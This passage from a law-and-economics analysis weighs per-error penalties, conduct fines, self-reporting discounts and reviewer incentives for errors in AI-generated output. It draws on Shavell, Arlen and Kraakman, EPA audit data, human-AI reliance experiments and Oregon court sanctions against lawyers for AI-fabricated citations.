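Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors that should decide between making people pay for harm and regulating their conduct: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay, whether they are likely to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For small AI errors, the deployer usually knows more than the regulator about its error rate and the cost of checking, which favours a per-error penalty. But the deployer is also likely to escape paying for most errors, which favours a conduct-based fine.

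Suppose only one escaped error in a thousand is discovered. The correct per-error penalty is then $100,000. A deployer that has $10,000 in assets and does no checking has an 18% chance of losing everything. Its expected loss is about $1,800, so it won't spend $4,000 on a round of checking. A conduct-based fine of $10,000 would lead it to do two rounds if the chance of inspection were above 80%. That requires frequent inspection, but the regulator can at least decide how often to inspect. It has little control over whether patients notice errors.

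Errors that victims can't trace may still be easy for an auditor to find. If a regulator picks 500 of the 10,000 outputs at random and compares them with the underlying records, each escaped error has a 5% chance of discovery. A penalty of $2,000 for each error found then gives the deployer the right incentive, and nobody has to decide how many rounds of checking it should do. This approach is more practical when errors are frequent, because even a modest sample will contain some. When the correct output can be determined from the records, penalizing errors found in a random sample is probably better than fining deployers for poor checking.

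The case for regulating conduct is stronger for omissions, because an auditor has to redo much of the work to find them, which makes a large sample expensive. A rule that staff must open the patient's file before approving a letter is easier to enforce, since the records system can log who opened which file, though not whether they read it properly.

The regulator can use both triggers. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. In the 10,000-output example, with a $1,000 per-error penalty capped at $10,000 in total, doing no checking is $3,000 cheaper than doing two rounds. A conduct-based fine added to this penalty only has to cover that difference, instead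 of the full $8,000.

The combination also makes sham checking less attractive. If inspectors recognise a sham one time in ten, a conduct-based fine on its own needs an *aA* of $72,000. Alongside the capped per-error penalty, it needs an *aA* of about $22,000, because a deployer that fakes its checks still pays the penalty for errors they miss.

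## Does a penalty on errors discourage looking for them?

A deployer that looks for errors also creates evidence of them. In most of the examples so far, checking removes some errors and doesn't change the chance that anyone discovers the rest. Craswell's careful firms were less likely to pay than careless ones, but a firm that investigates itself can become more likely to pay.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified the problem in companies that monitor their employees. Monitoring lowers a company's expected fines by deterring some wrongs, but raises them by making the authorities more likely to learn of the wrongs that still happen. If the second effect is larger, a higher fine makes monitoring less attractive.

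Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example in which monitoring increases the fines a company expects to pay. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and each has a one-in-five chance of detection, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but each has a one-in-two chance of detection, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. No fine, however large, would make monitoring worthwhile. They also cite the securities firm Princeton Newport, whose trading records led the government to suspect an employee and whose taped telephone calls later became evidence against the firm.

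Their article is about deliberate misconduct, though they note that the basic conclusions also hold for unintentional wrongs under strict liability. One step works differently with AI, because employees may behave better if they fear detection, but an AI system makes the same errors whether or not anyone audits it. An audit reduces errors only if the deployer acts on the results, for instance by changing the system's instructions or retraining the staff who approve its output.

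### Errors prevented and evidence created

When a deployer audits its output, its expected per-error bill falls by

*f* × (*q* × errors prevented − errors remaining × rise in *q*).

If the second term is larger than the first, the bill goes up, and it goes up by more when *f* is higher.

In the 10,000-output example, 50 errors escape after two rounds of checking, and *q* is 10%. Suppose the deployer could also audit each batch after sending it. What the deployer learns would cut the errors in the next batch from 50 to 40, but the written findings would raise *q* to 15%. The first term is 0.1 × 10, or 1, and the second is 40 × 0.05, or 2. The audit therefore raises the expected bill by the penalty for one discovered error.

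Suppose also that the audit costs $1,500 and saves the deployer $2,000 in handling complaints. With no penalty, the deployer gains $500 by auditing. If the deployer still does two rounds of checking before release, a $400 penalty reduces that gain to $100, and a $1,000 penalty turns it into a loss of $500. The deployer stops auditing once the penalty passes $500, even though the audit would also prevent $1,000 of harm to other people.

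A penalty can give a company too little incentive to monitor even when monitoring lowers its expected fines. In a second example from Arlen and Kraakman, monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one from one in five to one in three. If the fine is three times the harm, the usual *h*/*q*, monitoring prevents three wrongs but reduces the company's expected fines by only the harm from one. The fine would have to be nine times the harm to give the company the full value of monitoring. The company would then expect to pay three times the harm for each remaining wrong, so it would overspend on other precautions and give up useful work.

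### Before release and after it

The conflict is much milder for checks made before release. If staff correct a wrong dose in a draft, no error has escaped, so there is nothing to penalise. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which do not affect the chance of detection, from policing measures, which raise it. They find that strict liability generally works well for prevention and badly for policing. By this distinction, a per-error penalty suits checking drafts but not auditing letters already sent.

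Checking drafts still leaves some evidence. If a log records that staff corrected one in ten of the morning's drafts and approved the afternoon's unread, a court could conclude that the clinic knew the tool was unreliable. That knowledge matters most under a fault-based rule.

An error found after release may already have harmed someone. Finding it can still be valuable, because a clinic can call the patient before the next dose. But the patient is also the person most likely to complain. Under a $1,000 penalty, a known error with a 10% chance of discovery costs the clinic $100 on average if it keeps quiet, and $1,000 if it gives a warning that makes discovery certain. The penalty can therefore discourage the clinic from warning the patient as well as from looking for errors. A lawyer who corrects a brief without admitting why has a similar motive.

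### The first error found under a flat penalty

Under a flat penalty, almost all of the cost of looking for errors comes from the first one found. The deployer that does seven rounds of checking under a flat $33,000 penalty has a 14.5% chance of paying it, an average cost of about $4,800. If an audit then finds one error that the deployer cannot conceal, the deployer owes the full $33,000, about $28,200 more than it expected to pay. So a careful deployer, with only one or two errors left, has a strong reason not to look for them.

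Once the deployer is sure to pay a flat penalty, the penalty no longer discourages it from looking for more errors. If a patient has already proved one error, the deployer can search the rest of the batch and warn everyone affected without owing more. Under a per-error penalty, each further error it reveals would cost another $1,000.

A deployer with 50 escaped errors is in nearly the same position before anyone complains, because it already has a 99.3% chance of paying. Under the flat rule, the audit described above would raise its expected penalty by only about $140, compared with $1,000 under the per-error rule, so the deployer would go ahead with it. A flat penalty does little to discourage audits by large, careless deployers, for the same reason it does little to make them check.

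### A lower price for reported errors

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose charging people less if they report what they have done. Someone who reports a harmful act pays the penalty for an unreported act multiplied by the chance of being caught, or slightly less. In the 10,000-output example that is $1,000 × 0.1, or $100 per error, which equals the harm. A deployer that knows about an error then has no reason to hide it. It still expects to pay $100 for each error that gets past its checks, so it checks as much as before. The regulator has fewer deployers to investigate, and deployers that dislike risk can pay a fixed amount instead of risking the larger penalty.

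This works if deployers already know about their errors. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, note that people in Kaplow and Shavell's model know all their violations without investigating. Real companies often have to investigate to find theirs. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas plants for leaks. A deployer with 10,000 letters faces a similar search, and if a reported error costs the same $100 as an unknown one, it has no reason to pay for that search.

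A larger discount can make the search worthwhile, but it also weakens the incentive to check before release. Suppose the deployer could find every escaped error for $1,000 by comparing its letters with records that arrive later. After two rounds of checking, 50 errors escape, and the deployer expects to pay $5,000 in penalties if it doesn't look for them. It will therefore look only if the penalty for a reported error is below $80. But below $80, the second round of checking costs more than it saves, so the deployer does only one round and 100 errors escape. Below $40, it does no checking before release and reports all 200 errors. In this example, no penalty for reported errors leads the deployer both to do two rounds of checking and to look for the errors that escape.

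The bargain may still be worthwhile if the deployer corrects the errors it finds. With one round and a search, the total cost to society is lower than before as long as prompt correction reduces the harm of each error from $100 to below $80. That seems likely for a wrong dose, but correction probably comes too late for a missed appointment.

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, found the same trade-off in a laboratory. Their subjects chose the probability of an accident, between 5% and 95%, and earned more by taking less care. They were fined if an audit revealed an accident. Six of the seven versions of the experiment also let them report accidents at various penalties, and in some they had to pay to learn whether an accident had happened. When learning this was free, a suitable penalty led to many reports without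 reducing care, but when subjects had to pay, getting many reports meant more accidents. The subjects knew the exact audit rate, which a deployer rarely does, but the result supports the theory in the case that matters most for AI output, where finding errors takes effort.

### What American companies reported

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such a discount since 1995. Its Audit Policy divides a fine into one part for the company's economic gain and another for the gravity of the violation. As Pfaff and Sanchirico describe the rules, the agency waives the whole gravity part if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. If the company found the violation some other way, the agency reduces the gravity part by 75%. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

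By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The EPA took this as a sign of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations reported under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement.

| Type of violation | Found by ordinary enforcement | Reported under the Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|
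| Reporting and record-keeping | 17.0% | 91.5% |
| Other, including emissions | 83.0% | 8.5% |

The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify the authorities of batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The fines proposed before any discount also suggest that self-reported violations were less serious.

Some of this gap exists because the policy excludes serious harm, and three large cases supplied 1,493 of the roughly 3,400 self-reported violations. But *Corporate self-policing and the environment* also found that companies mostly used the policy for violations of reporting requirements, and that large companies used it more. The study compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 violators that did not. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, although a higher chance of being caught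 should make the discount more attractive. However, Murphy and Stranlund cite a 2005 study by Stafford that found better compliance among hazardous waste facilities under federal and state audit policies.

A similar discount for AI errors would probably bring in many reports of missing paperwork and wrong dates, because companies seem to report errors that are easy to find and admit. It would probably bring in fewer reports of omitted test results, which are hard to find and admit.

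### Credit for looking

Arlen and Kraakman consider adjusting the penalty to the deployer's own monitoring, so that the penalty always equals the harm divided by the actual chance of discovery. In the audit example, the penalty would be $1,000 per error without an audit and $667 with one. Auditing would then reduce the total expected penalty from $5,000 to $4,000, a saving equal to the $1,000 of harm prevented. The regulator would have to work out how much each deployer's audit had raised *q*, and in 1997 Arlen and Kraakman knew of no legal system that did this.

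The adjustment also gives a deployer no reason to report an error it has already found. For most corporate misconduct, they therefore prefer a high default penalty that drops if the company has monitored properly, investigated and reported what it found. The drop has to be large. Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of discovering an error that the deployer knows about. With a $1,000 default, staying silent costs the deployer $300 on average, so it would not report the error even if doing so reduced the penalty to $667. The default would have to exceed about $2,200 before reporting at that reduced penalty cost less than silence. The reduced penalty must also be high enough to cover the harm, or the deployer loses its reason to prevent errors.

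Someone then has to judge whether the monitoring was any good. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about which compliance systems work, so companies adopt cosmetic ones that lower their liability without reducing misconduct. Its review of the evidence suggests that many have done so. A deployer could likewise audit only the letters it expects to be correct and file the results.

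Many American states instead protected the findings, by keeping environmental audits out of court or granting immunity for violations that companies disclosed. If *q* stayed at 10%, the audit in the example would lower the expected bill by $1,000. But Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust officials to ignore what an audit had told them. Keeping an audit secret also stops anyone from using it against the individuals responsible. For AI errors, secrecy could leave patients without the evidence they need to seek compensation.

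### Records that every deployer must keep

A duty to keep records works in the opposite way, by making evidence available whether or not the deployer looks for errors. If compulsory logs raised *q* to 15% for everyone, the audit would no longer affect *q*. The audit would then cut the expected number of discovered errors from 7.5 to 6, so a higher penalty would encourage it. Even logs that raised *q* only slightly above 12% would stop the audit from adding to the bill.

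The EU AI Act's upcoming duty to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months is an example, but a log may record what a letter said and who approved it without showing that the dose was wrong. Some errors also take longer than six months to surface, and a deployer worried about what its logs might reveal can delete them as soon as the law allows.

Logs can also protect a deployer. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) wants courts to use the record of each interaction as the main evidence of who was responsible, and would make such logging part of a developer's duty of care. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log could show where the agent went beyond his instructions. But a deployer that expects its logs to clear it has a reason to keep them only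 if the law excuses those who were not at fault, because under a strict per-error penalty the same log would just prove the error.

Recent rules rely more on compulsion than on rewards. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical incidents, but Yao describes no reduction in penalties for coming forward. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, adds duties to disclose evidence. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, it also lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, so a developer gains less from having no records. The AI Act comes closest to a reward, because Article 99 requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company reported its own infringement. But it specifies no particular reduction, so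 a deployer deciding whether to audit cannot calculate how much self-reporting would reduce the fine.

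## Do people who check AI output respond to penalties as the theory predicts?

In the examples so far, the deployer has been a single decision-maker that both pays the fines and does the checking. In practice, a clinic pays the fine and a staff member reads the letters. A penalty leads to more checking only if it changes what the staff member stands to gain or lose, and if people respond to such stakes roughly as the theory assumes.

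### When it pays to accept the AI's answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, analyse a person who sees an AI's answer and can either accept it or work out the answer alone. A right answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Working alone also takes effort, which costs λ. The AI is right with probability *P*_AI and the person with probability *P*_H. On average, accepting the AI's answer is worth

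*P*_AI × γ − (1 − *P*_AI) × β,

and working alone is worth

*P*_H × γ − (1 − *P*_H) × β − λ.

The person accepts if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ/(γ + β).

A right answer earns the reward and avoids the penalty, so being right instead of wrong is worth γ + β. Working alone is worth the effort only if the person is more accurate than the AI by more than λ/(γ + β).

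Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time when working alone, the effort costs 20 cents, and a right answer earns 50 cents.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gap, λ/(γ + β) | AI accuracy above which the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 points | 50% |
| $0.50 | 20 points | 70% |
| $1.50 | 10 points | 80% |
| $9.50 | 2 points | 88% |
| $99.50 | 0.2 points | 89.8% |

A larger penalty narrows the gap but never closes it, because people always have some reason to avoid the effort. Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives and point out that it makes even a rational, well-informed person rely on an AI less accurate than that person.

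Some of the gap is desirable, though, because reviewers' time costs money. Suppose a reviewer in the 10,000-output example personally paid the expected penalty of $100 per escaped error and received no reward. Each round of checking costs 40 cents per output, so it is worth doing only if it raises the chance that an output is right by more than 0.4 percentage points. The first round raises it by one point, the second by half a point and the third by a quarter, so the reviewer stops after two, which is also the best number for society. The remaining gap is the right size if the penalty equals the harm from an escaped error.

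### An experiment with bonuses

Holstein and colleagues propose to close the gap with a bonus θ for people who work alone and get the answer right. The rule then becomes

*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H + (θ × *P*_H − λ)/(γ + β),

and the gap disappears when θ = λ/*P*_H. For the reviewer in the table, that is about 22 cents. A larger bonus creates the opposite problem, because the reviewer then works alone even when the AI is more accurate.

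To test the idea, they recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each person saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose from 16 categories. People and the AI were about equally good at a third of the images, the AI was better at another third, and people were better at the rest. Each person received one of three payment schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80:

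- In the standard scheme, every right answer earned 6p.
- In the fixed-bonus scheme, every right answer earned 3p, plus 3p if the person had chosen to work alone.
- In the targeted-bonus scheme, every right answer earned 3p, plus 6p for working alone, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Standard | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
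| Accepted it where the AI is better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted it where people are better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Right answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people are better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to work alone but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but mostly on images where relying on it made sense. On images where people were better than the AI, acceptance of its output was already low and fell by only seven to nine points.

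The last row suggests that some people gamed the fixed bonus by choosing to work alone and then entering the answer the AI had just shown them. Several participants said as much. The 45% overstates the gaming, because others must have agreed with the AI honestly, and there were more chances to agree once more people were working alone. Still, the bonus evidently led some people to pretend to work independently, much as a conduct-based fine can encourage sham checking.

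The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on reliance. Overall accuracy differed between schemes by about one percentage point, or a tenth of a standard deviation, which an ordinary test could not distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group. The reported significance depends on a method that weights some participants more than others. The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people who received it finished about 24 images, versus 25 under the standard scheme.

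The experiment varied the reward for correct answers and imposed no penalty for wrong ones. In the model, only the sum γ + β matters, so a 6p reward has the same effect as a 3p reward with a 3p penalty. The experiment did not test whether people treat the two alike.

### Experiments that disagree about money

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested a per-error penalty in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In three of their five experiments (2,508 participants in total), some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. In Studies 2 and 3 people could ask for its advice, and in Study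 4 the advice appeared automatically.

| With AI advice available | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice, no money at stake | 5.44 of 6 | 5.27 of 6 | automatic |
| Requests for advice, money at stake | 4.93 of 6 | 4.53 of 6 | automatic |
| Right answers, no money at stake | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| Right answers, money at stake | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 1% | 2% | 1% |
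| Declined to answer, money at stake | 2% | 8% | 7% |

People responded to the penalty in the direction the theory predicts, but they still did far worse than they could have. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 4, people with AI advice and money at stake declined 7% of the questions, got 14% right and got the other 79% wrong. At the stated rates, they lost an average of 6.5 cents per question. People without AI declined 39%, got 27% right and lost an average of less than a cent per question.

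Misplaced confidence probably explains much of this. In Study 2, people with money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 with AI advice available and at 38 without it. The acceptance rule depends on what a person believes *P*_AI to be, so a penalty has little effect on someone who thinks the AI is right. Schwartz was in the same position, because he never imagined that ChatGPT could invent a case.

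Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a larger effect with reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Their AI assistant gave the right answer to some problems and confidently gave the tempting one to others. Of 450 participants in their third study, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When these people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. But the study changed pay and feedback together, and immediate feedback, which clinic staff rarely get, could by itself have taught people that the assistant made mistakes.

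Money made little difference in an experiment at Google DeepMind that came closer to the work of checking AI output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Some worked with an AI assistant that searched the web, and its display could include its evidence, reasoning and verdict. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

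On the sentences where the AI was least confident, the bonus did not significantly improve accuracy. Without an assistant, accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one. With an assistant that showed only its search results and evidence, accuracy was 73.3% with no bonus and 72.4% with one. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdicts, people did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, and the bonus did not change that. The bonus seemed to make people spend longer on each sentence. It also improved unassisted accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, though that result was only just significant.

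| Experiment | People | What they were paid for | Effect on people with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 2,508 in three studies | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Fewer requests for advice, more right answers |
| Shaw and Nave | 450 | 20 cents and a lottery ticket per right answer, with feedback | Rejected wrong advice twice as often |
| Jain and colleagues | About 70 per group | Extra pay for at least 80% accuracy | No significant change in accuracy or over-reliance |

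Differences in how people were paid may explain part of the disagreement. The first two experiments paid for each answer, while the DeepMind bonus required 80% accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time has an 11% chance of reaching that threshold over 36 ratings. Improving to 75% raises the chance only to 29%, so the extra effort would often go unrewarded.

But the experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. The AI was wrong on nearly every film question, so anyone who grew suspicious gained by ignoring it. The DeepMind raters worked on sentences that were hard for both people and AI, so trying harder may not have helped. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online workers, which found that performance pay improves quality only in tasks where more effort improves it. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which larger rewards did reduce over-reliance.

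No experiment appears to directly compare per-error with flat penalties for people checking AI output. The existing studies mostly compare having stakes with having none, over a few dozen items at most. None of them tests the case where the two rules should differ most, which is when the expected number of discovered errors is high.

Most research in this area also measures reliance on AI rather than checking. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI that might be wrong. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI's answer, but only six examined whether they verified it. Measuring reliance doesn't establish whether people checked, because they can reject an answer without checking it or check it and miss the error. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a paper on how to pay participants in such studies,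 notes that few studies discuss the effect of their incentives, and that pay can replace the stakes of the decision as the main motive. A volunteer's wrong answer to a film question harms nobody, so these experiments may be a poor guide to how a fine affects a nurse who already worries about wrong doses.

### Accountability before language models

Psychologists began studying this problem in cockpit automation in the 1990s. They divided mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid. Williams's categories describe what is wrong with the text rather than what the person does.

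In one of the experiments in Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to report six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions in 3.92 cases out of six, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They underestimated the aid, thinking it reported 81% of events when it reported 94%. Overall, though, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

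Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for speed or steering did not have the same effect. The study involved no money, but it shows that people can check more carefully when they expect to have to justify their accuracy. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students in a simulated combat task. Those with a less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated the difference.

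Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling the pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

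Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this link does not prove that the feeling caused the checking. Accountability may also still affect professionals, even though the experimenter's instruction had no effect on the pilots. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so the instruction may have added little. An office worker who approves AI letters might respond more to such an instruction.

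### Can a small fine make people less careful?

A penalty could also backfire. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of them introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was dropped.

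Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have feared a worse consequence, and learned from the fine that there was none. Either could happen in a clinic. A nurse who reads every letter out of concern for patients might read less carefully if the clinic announced a $2 penalty for each missed error.

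The finding comes from ten centres in one city and a single size of fine. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues later asked people how they would behave in a similar situation and found no such increase (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, 2020). Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the result suggests that the original effect may depend on local circumstances. Larger charges for continued violations can work, as they seem to have done with factories in Chongqing.

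In Cooter's terms, the parents treated the fine as a price, though the centres meant it as a sanction. A per-error penalty is meant to work as a price, so this is a problem only if the penalty is below *h*/*q*. The danger is a token fine, which may weaken people's existing reasons to be careful without covering the harm.

### From the firm's penalty to the reviewer

Most reviewers earn a salary that stays the same when their employer pays a $1,000 penalty. Suppose a reviewer in the 10,000-output example expects to lose only $10 per escaped error, perhaps through a worse appraisal, instead of the full $100. A round of checking that takes 40 cents of effort is then worth doing only if it raises the chance that an output is right by at least four percentage points. Even the first round raises it by only one point, so the reviewer has no personal reason to check anything.

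Quotas widen the gap because reviewers lose more by taking extra time. In the earlier example, with a $1.50 penalty for a wrong answer, the reviewer accepts an AI that is right 80% of the time. If working alone also means losing 30 cents of a speed bonus, λ rises from 20 to 50 cents and the reviewer accepts an AI that is right only 65% of the time. Holstein and colleagues are particularly worried about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where caseloads are heavy and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgement.

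Time limits can also reduce accuracy directly. In another of Shaw and Nave's studies, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per problem cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the AI at least twice, accuracy on problems where the AI was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. People followed wrong advice about three-quarters of the time, and the limit did not measurably change that rate.

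Blame can also push reviewers towards accepting the AI's answer. Suppose a reviewer loses $1.50 for a mistake of their own but only 50 cents for passing on the AI's mistake, because they can blame the software. With the other figures unchanged, the reviewer accepts any AI that is right at least 60% of the time, compared with 80% if both mistakes cost $1.50. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountable people sometimes make worse decisions because they anticipate what a third party would prefer. A reviewer whose manager trusts the AI may feel safer agreeing with it, even when they think it is wrong.

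An employer can pass a per-error penalty on to its reviewers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models (2025)* describes such a rule for 16 students who checked examples that language models had extracted from research papers. If a second student found a mistake in the first student's work, the first lost $3 and the second gained $3. The reward gives the second student a reason to look hard, so the rule raises both the cost of an error and the chance that someone finds it. The paper did not compare this rule with any other, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

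An employer can also relax quotas, hire more reviewers or change what reviewers see on the screen, all without changing anyone's pay. In the DeepMind experiments, showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict raised accuracy on the hardest sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%, a bigger improvement than any bonus achieved. But in a later round, more practised raters reached 74.1% with no assistant, and the evidence no longer helped. A penalty on the employer gives it a reason to keep testing such changes, even if the penalty is never passed on to the reviewers.

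## What happened when courts fined lawyers for AI-fabricated citations?

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Oregon's Court of Appeals penalized lawyers for citing made-up law in three briefs. It fined them for each error in the first brief, capped the fine for the second, and ordered the lawyers behind the third to pay the other side's legal fees.

### A tariff, a cap and a bill for fees

The first brief, in *Ringo*, cited two nonexistent cases and attributed a false statement of law to a real one. The lawyer owed $2,000, at $500 for each citation and $1,000 for the statement. Lagesen called the situation exceptionally grave because the lawyer had breached professional duties, false citations take court time away from other people's cases, and the rule of law depends on lawyers who know the real precedents. To set the amounts, though, the court looked at what other courts had charged,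 and it judged its own figures reasonable for what appeared to be a first offence. The amounts are therefore more like a going rate than an estimate of harm divided by the chance of discovery.

In March 2026 the court applied the tariff to a much worse brief, in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*. The Volokh Conspiracy law blog's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* reprints long extracts. The judges found at least 15 invented cases and at least nine invented quotations, enough for a fine of at least $16,500. They capped it at $10,000 because the lawyer had answered the court before the *Ringo* decision came out, had explained in detail how the errors arose, and had reportedly introduced new office procedures. The brief also misdescribed real cases, but the judges did not count those errors once they had decided on a cap.

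The average fine per error fell from $667 in *Ringo* to at most $417 in *Doiban*. The cap cannot have influenced the lawyer in *Doiban*, who filed the brief in November 2024, but it may influence other lawyers if they now assume that a bad brief in Oregon can cost them at most $10,000. The cap also saved the court some of the counting that any per-error rule requires.

In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the lawyers to pay $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of their opponent's legal work instead of applying the tariff. Their opening brief had cited nine cases and misused six, either by inventing quotations or by attributing law to the cases that they could not plausibly support. Unlike in the earlier cases, an eligible party had asked for fees. The court thought that the award was a significant sum that would compensate for the harm, and that the conduct was unlikely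 to recur. It refused to dismiss the appeal, because the client had apparently played no part in the errors.

Under the tariff, six false quotations or statements of law would have cost at least $6,000. A fee award depends instead on the time the opponent loses and the rate their lawyer charges, which ties the penalty to only part of the harm. The court added nothing for its own time, and the award includes no multiplier for false citations that nobody discovers. People who represent themselves cannot recover fees, so a brief that could cost its author $8,000 against an opponent with a lawyer could cost nothing against one without.

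### The same tariff with a much larger bill

Nine days after *Ringo*, a federal court in Oregon applied the same per-error fines in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. According to the Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles*, the plaintiffs' three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. The court did not cap the total and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. It also struck the briefs, permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, and awarded the defendants their legal fees.

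Those fees and costs came to $94,704.38, according to *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026). The $15,500 fine was only 14% of the total of about $110,000. A local lawyer who had failed to take a meaningful part in the case had to pay 15% of the fees, or about $14,200, almost as much as the fine.

*Couvrette* and *Doiban* involved nearly the same number of counted errors, 23 and 24, but the total in *Couvrette* was eleven times as large. The *Couvrette* judge, quoted in ABA Journal, called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume" and said that the plaintiffs and their lawyers had not been candid or apologetic enough. One of the clients may also have helped produce the false citations. In another federal case in Oregon, a firm promptly admitted citing two invented cases and took steps that satisfied the court. Under the tariff,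 those citations would have cost $1,000.

This pattern extends beyond Oregon. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline, but that a lawyer's candour, delay, concealment or blame-shifting after someone notices it often determines how severe the consequences become. That gives lawyers a good reason to own up, but less guidance on how long to spend checking before they file.

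### What other courts charged

Most courts have chosen a lump sum. A footnote in *Ringo* lists penalties of $10,000 in California, $2,500 in Georgia, and $1,000 in Illinois, and a $1,000 donation to charity in Utah. The Georgia court imposed the maximum its rules allowed.

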